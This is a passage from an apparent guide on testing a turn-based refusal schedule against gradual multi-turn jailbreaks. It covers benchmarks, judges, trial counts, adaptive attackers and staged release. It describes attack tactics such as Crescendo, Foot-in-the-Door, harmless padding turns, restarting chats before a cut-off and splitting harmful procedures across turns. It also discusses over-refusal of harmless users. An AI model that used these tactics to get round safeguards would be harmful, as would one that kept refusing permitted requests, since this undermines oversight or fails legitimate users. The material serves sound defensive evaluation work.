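The first four versions measure what each schedule does and whether the two work better together. The fifth tests the timing. Under the earlier invented rule, the false-refusal rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each turn. If 90 of every 100 harmless conversations last two turns and 10 last fifty, this schedule would produce about 19 false refusals. A constant threshold with a 2.8% chance of a false refusal per turn would produce the same number, but it would be stricter than the schedule until about turn 19 and more lenient afterwards.

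If the schedule stops more attacks than this constant threshold, the schedule's timing helps. If the constant threshold does as well or better, the developer should use it instead, since it is simpler and has no lenient period for an attacker to return to. The constant threshold could well be the better choice, because so many of the recorded jailbreaks happened in the first two turns.

The matching constant rate depends on how long real conversations last. If every conversation had fifty turns, it would be 3.45%. Even when the totals are equal, the false refusals can fall on different people. In the example, short conversations would account for about two of the 19 false refusals under the schedule and five under the constant threshold. The developer should therefore report the results for each conversation length as well as the total.

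Version 3 needs a similar control. A sixth version with a lower temperature throughout would show whether lowering it only late in a conversation works any better.

### Stopping length from giving away the answer

A badly chosen set of test conversations could make any length-based rule look excellent. In CoSafe, the collection that Mishra and colleagues examined, all 750 gradual attacks are longer than any of the 1,050 comparison conversations, so counting turns gives a perfect AUROC of 1.0. GPT-4o-mini, which read the full conversations, reached only 0.66.

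The model did worse than the turn counter partly because many of the comparison conversations are single-message attacks rather than harmless conversations. The scoring penalises a detector for correctly recognising those attacks as harmful, but gives a turn counter full credit for distinguishing slow attacks from fast ones.

Mishra and colleagues' simple risk sum also had a nearly perfect AUROC on CoSafe, at 0.9999. When they compared the same attacks with 132 ordinary chats of equal length, the AUROC fell to 0.08, which means the ordinary chats nearly always scored as riskier than the attacks. Length does not explain all of that fall, because the new comparison conversations were also harmless. The cut-off they had chosen on CoSafe flagged every one of 120 ordinary chats.

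The researchers' own benchmark, CRA-Bench, removes conversation length as a clue, because all its conversations have eight user turns. CRA-Net, their small neural network, reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the first version. They then had a language model reword the templates behind the conversations, and CRA-Net scored 0.829 on the reworded benchmark, so it had partly learned to recognise particular phrases. When they left each of the three kinds of attack out of training in turn, CRA-Net did worse than guessing on two of them.

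Tests on conversations written by people can expose further weaknesses. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 on synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on the human-written three-turn test, where CRA-Net scored 0.919 and Qwen3Guard 0.997. A developer who tested Llama Guard 3 only on synthetic conversations would have overestimated it.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee good decisions, because it measures how well a detector ranks attacks above ordinary chats, not how it performs at a chosen cut-off. With the cut-off carried over from the synthetic data, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats.

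The test set needs conversations of many lengths, such as 3, 10, 20 and 40 turns, with the same share of attacks at each length. If every conversation were the same length, attacks and harmless conversations would meet the same cut-offs, which would not be enough to test a schedule. In the balanced set, length doesn't predict intent, but a schedule could still help if the classifier missed more attacks in long conversations. Records of actual use are needed to measure whether attackers are more common at turn 40, because the test set fixes the share of attacks at each length.

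The tests also need to vary the content of the earlier turns. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents for an online shop against users who wanted something the shop's policy forbade, such as a gift card sent to an unapproved email address. In one version, the user spread the attack over many short turns. In another, the user first completed an unrelated, legitimate task. The conversations were about equally long in both versions, but the failure rate for the two models compared was 39.9% when the attack was spread out and 57.2% when it followed the unrelated task.

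A turn counter would treat those conversations alike, so the adversarial group should include attacks that follow real, harmless work. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tried resending the full policy to the agent just before the attack, but this made no useful difference. The failure rate was 50.4% without the reminder and 51.3% with it. A developer who prefers reminders to refusals should therefore test them as a separate version of the system.

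### What to measure

A single attack success rate would hide most of what the developer needs to know. At least five measures are necessary.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Attack success by turn | At each turn, the share of surviving attacks that succeed (the hazard), and the share of all attacks that have succeeded so far |
| Turns to detection | The number of turns from the first harmful step to the first refusal or alarm, and the share of attacks never detected |
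| False refusals per conversation | Wrongly refused requests divided by harmless conversations, for each length |
| Task completion | The share of harmless tasks that users finish |
| Recovery | The share of wrongly refused users who still finish their task, and the extra turns they need |

The average number of turns to detection can mislead unless developers also report the share of attacks missed. A detector that catches only two attacks out of ten, both immediately, has a better average than one that catches all ten by the third turn. Developers also have to state where the count starts and ends. Mishra and colleagues define their measure relative to the turn where the attack begins, but elsewhere report it as the number of turns before the conversation ends.

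Task completion matters because a system that refuses everyone would score well on refusal rate alone. Hashemi Rad and colleagues combine the two measures in a score called Paired Selective Trustworthiness. For each attack, *r* is 1 if the agent explicitly refuses the forbidden request and handles the rest safely, and 0 otherwise. Each attack has one or more matching legitimate tasks, which the agent attempts in separate conversations, and *c* is the share it completes. The score is the average of *r* × *c* over all attacks. An agent that resists an attack and completes two of three matching tasks gets 0.67 for that attack. It gets 0 if it gives in to the attack or refuses all three tasks.

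A defence can reduce an agent's failures under attack and still lower its combined score. Policy-Guard, in which a second model checks each proposed action against the shop's policy, reduced failures under attack for all six agents, by 9.4 percentage points on average. But it lowered the combined score from 66.4% to 63.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and slightly for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tool-Guard, which uses fixed checks written from the policy, reduced failures by a little less, 8.4 points, and raised the combined score for every agent.

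The benchmark also tests a form of recovery. Once the simulated attacker has run out of tactics, it asks for something the policy allows, if there is such an option. An agent that keeps refusing fails the test. The failure rates therefore include some refusals of legitimate requests and aren't the same as attack success rates.

To measure recovery from a wrong refusal, the developer should have a harmless simulated user respond as a real one might, for example by explaining the purpose of the request or rewording it. The test could allow three further turns and then check whether the user got the answer. A system that refuses everything after its first refusal would score zero. The test should also record how many users get the answer only by opening a new chat, because doing so loses the earlier conversation.

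### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

Most experiments use a language model to judge the replies, and the choice of judge can reverse the result. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared each attack's own measure of success with a stricter one that required three automated judges to agree. The table shows the results for two attacks on GPT-5.

| Attack | Success by its own judge | Success when all three judges agreed |
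|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 12.0% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% |

Foot-in-the-Door, which works up to a harmful request through smaller ones, looks about three times as effective as Crescendo by the first measure but less effective by the second. A developer who changed judges between versions of the system could easily mistake the resulting difference in scores for an effect of the schedule.

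Owiredu-Ashley also used three judges, which scored each reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and counted a conversation as a jailbreak if at least two judges gave a 4 or 5. All three agreed on all four jailbreaks. They disagreed mostly about whether a reply was an outright refusal or a softer one that acknowledged the topic. These disagreements hardly affect a count of jailbreaks, but they would matter to a developer who wanted to see refusals weakening before they failed.

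The setup had two weaknesses that a test of schedules should avoid. Owiredu-Ashley used the three models being tested as the judges, so each one scored some of its own replies, and there were too few conversations to tell whether this biased the scores. Each judge also received only the latest reply. If an attacker collected a harmful procedure in ten harmless-looking pieces, no judge would have received the whole procedure. The judges should also receive the full conversation, without any indication of which version of the system produced it.

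People should check a sample of the model's verdicts on whether replies are refusals. Hashemi Rad and colleagues had two outside annotators label 100 replies without seeing the model's verdicts. The annotators agreed with the model 95% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.90.

### How many trials are enough?

Owiredu-Ashley ran each combination of goal and model only once. The same model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, so each conversation needs several runs with different random seeds.

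Even if a defence blocks every attack in a long series of tests, some doubt remains. If attacks succeed with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successful attacks in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a successful attack, the true success rate could still be about 1%. If that were the rate for each turn, 26% of thirty-turn attacks would succeed. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a successful attack.

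The trials have to be independent, and 300 turns from ten conversations are not, because turns in the same conversation affect one another. Running 30 requests ten times each reveals little about a 31st request. The rule also applies only to the kinds of attack tested, not to new methods.

Comparing two versions can take even more data. If one version let 10% of attacks through and another 5%, the developer would need about 435 independent attacks on each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same goals for every version would normally reduce that number. NIST, the US standards agency, argues in its AI 800-3 guidance that evaluators should explicitly choose a statistical model to analyse their results. A suitable model here would account for turns in the same conversation and conversations with the same goal being related.

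### Attackers who know the schedule

A list of known jailbreaks is a weak test, because real attackers change their approach when one fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. Most of the defences had a reported attack success rate near zero when first published, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

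One of those defences, Prompt Sandwiching, resembles a reminder in a long conversation. It repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this and a similar defence, but an automated search that used the model's replies to improve its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

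Safeguards outside the model may withstand attacks better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker program learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The program eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter that checked replies before users saw them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But that filter had to stop the model revealing particular secrets, which is probably easier than recognising every form of harmful help.

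Testers should vary how much the attacker knows. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares attackers who don't know the defence with others who can query the defended system for up to ten rounds and use what they learn. It also includes attackers who reuse material they developed against a different system.

For a length-based rule, the best-informed attackers should know the starting cut-off, how fast it falls and what the system counts as a turn. They should be free to put a whole attack into one long message, pad it with harmless turns or start a new conversation just before the rule becomes strict. The developer should cap their total turns across all conversations, at 300 for example, because a cap on each conversation would hide what they gain by restarting. The number of turns allowed makes a large difference. In Zhang and colleagues'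 tests, the Chain of Attack method succeeded 81.1% of the time against GPT-5 with up to 50 exchanges and 45.9% with up to 10.

An automated attacker can also make a defence look better by failing to attack. In Owiredu-Ashley's early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. The developer should report such refusals separately from attacks that the safeguard stopped. Skilled people should also test the safeguard. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, who broke the defence in every scenario they tried, including ones where the fixed attacks had all failed.

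Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could fail at all. If a schedule only slows attackers down, developers also need to measure how much money or effort it takes to break. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, and FAR.AI found no general-purpose jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. The UK's AI Security Institute measures expert effort instead, and found a fortyfold difference between two models released six months apart. A developer could use either measure to compare how hard the schedule and the constant threshold are to break.

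### Switching it on in stages

Even if the schedule passes these tests, the developer still has to learn how it affects real users. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends first deciding what a safeguard must prevent and which attackers it must withstand. It then advises developers to list their safeguards, gather evidence with help from outsiders, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is enough. The advice is voluntary, like the draft US guidance in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

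*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, also recommends that developers report false alarms on harmless prompts and assess each way of offering a model separately. Separate assessment matters for a turn counter because turn 30 may be rare in a customer-service chat and routine in a companion app.

The first stage of release is silent logging. The system records each refusal the schedule would have triggered but lets the reply through, and reviewers check a sample. The developer learns which users the rule would interrupt, how late in their conversations, and whether attacks become more common as conversations lengthen. Logging can't show how users would respond to these refusals or how attackers would adapt to them, because nobody receives them yet.

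Developers can also use ordinary conversations from the logs to set the cut-off. When Mishra and colleagues chose a cut-off that caught 90% of synthetic attacks, CRA-Net flagged 80% of ordinary chats. When they allowed it to flag at most 1% of 1,000 ordinary chats, it caught 64% of the attacks. A version trained to ignore differences between kinds of attack caught all the attacks under the same limit. The researchers measured false alarms on the same chats they used to set the cut-off, so the rate on new chats could be higher. A developer should set aside some logs for a final check.

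The next step is a limited trial, in which the developer could apply the schedule to a random 1% of users, the constant threshold to another 1% and no change to a third group of the same size. Assignment should be by user, because the groups would be harder to compare if the same person met different rules in different chats. Conversations about self-harm need separate testing before the trial includes them, since a wrong refusal in one could be dangerous.

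A trial of this kind can measure false refusals, task completion and recovery, but it will provide little evidence about attacks if they are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, a group with 10,000 conversations would contain about ten, so the evidence on attacks would still have to come mainly from testers.

People in the trial need a quick way to appeal. A button beside the refusal could send the request to a person or a more careful automated check, and a successful appeal should restore the conversation as well as answer the request. The share of appeals that succeed helps show where the rule goes wrong, but a low number of appeals doesn't mean few mistakes, because many people will leave without appealing. For researchers whose work would keep triggering the safeguard, GovAI recommends access for vetted users, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes the model's restrictions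 for them.

Finally, the developer should write down what would end the trial before it starts. In the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which describes the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a developer sets limits on measured risk and keeps checking against them after release, for example by paying people to report jailbreaks. Similar limits could cover the harm that a safeguard does to users. For instance, a developer might agree to withdraw the schedule if:

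- it causes more than five additional false refusals per 1,000 harmless conversations;
- fewer than 90% of wrongly refused users finish their task within three more turns;
- the constant threshold stops at least as many attacks for the same number of false refusals;
- testers who know the schedule can get past it as cheaply as they could get past the unchanged system.

The numbers are invented, and the right ones depend on how severe the harm is. Setting them early makes it harder to excuse a bad result after months of work on the schedule. The developer should also repeat the tests whenever the model changes, because a schedule that suited the old model might make the new one stricter at points where it already refuses too much.
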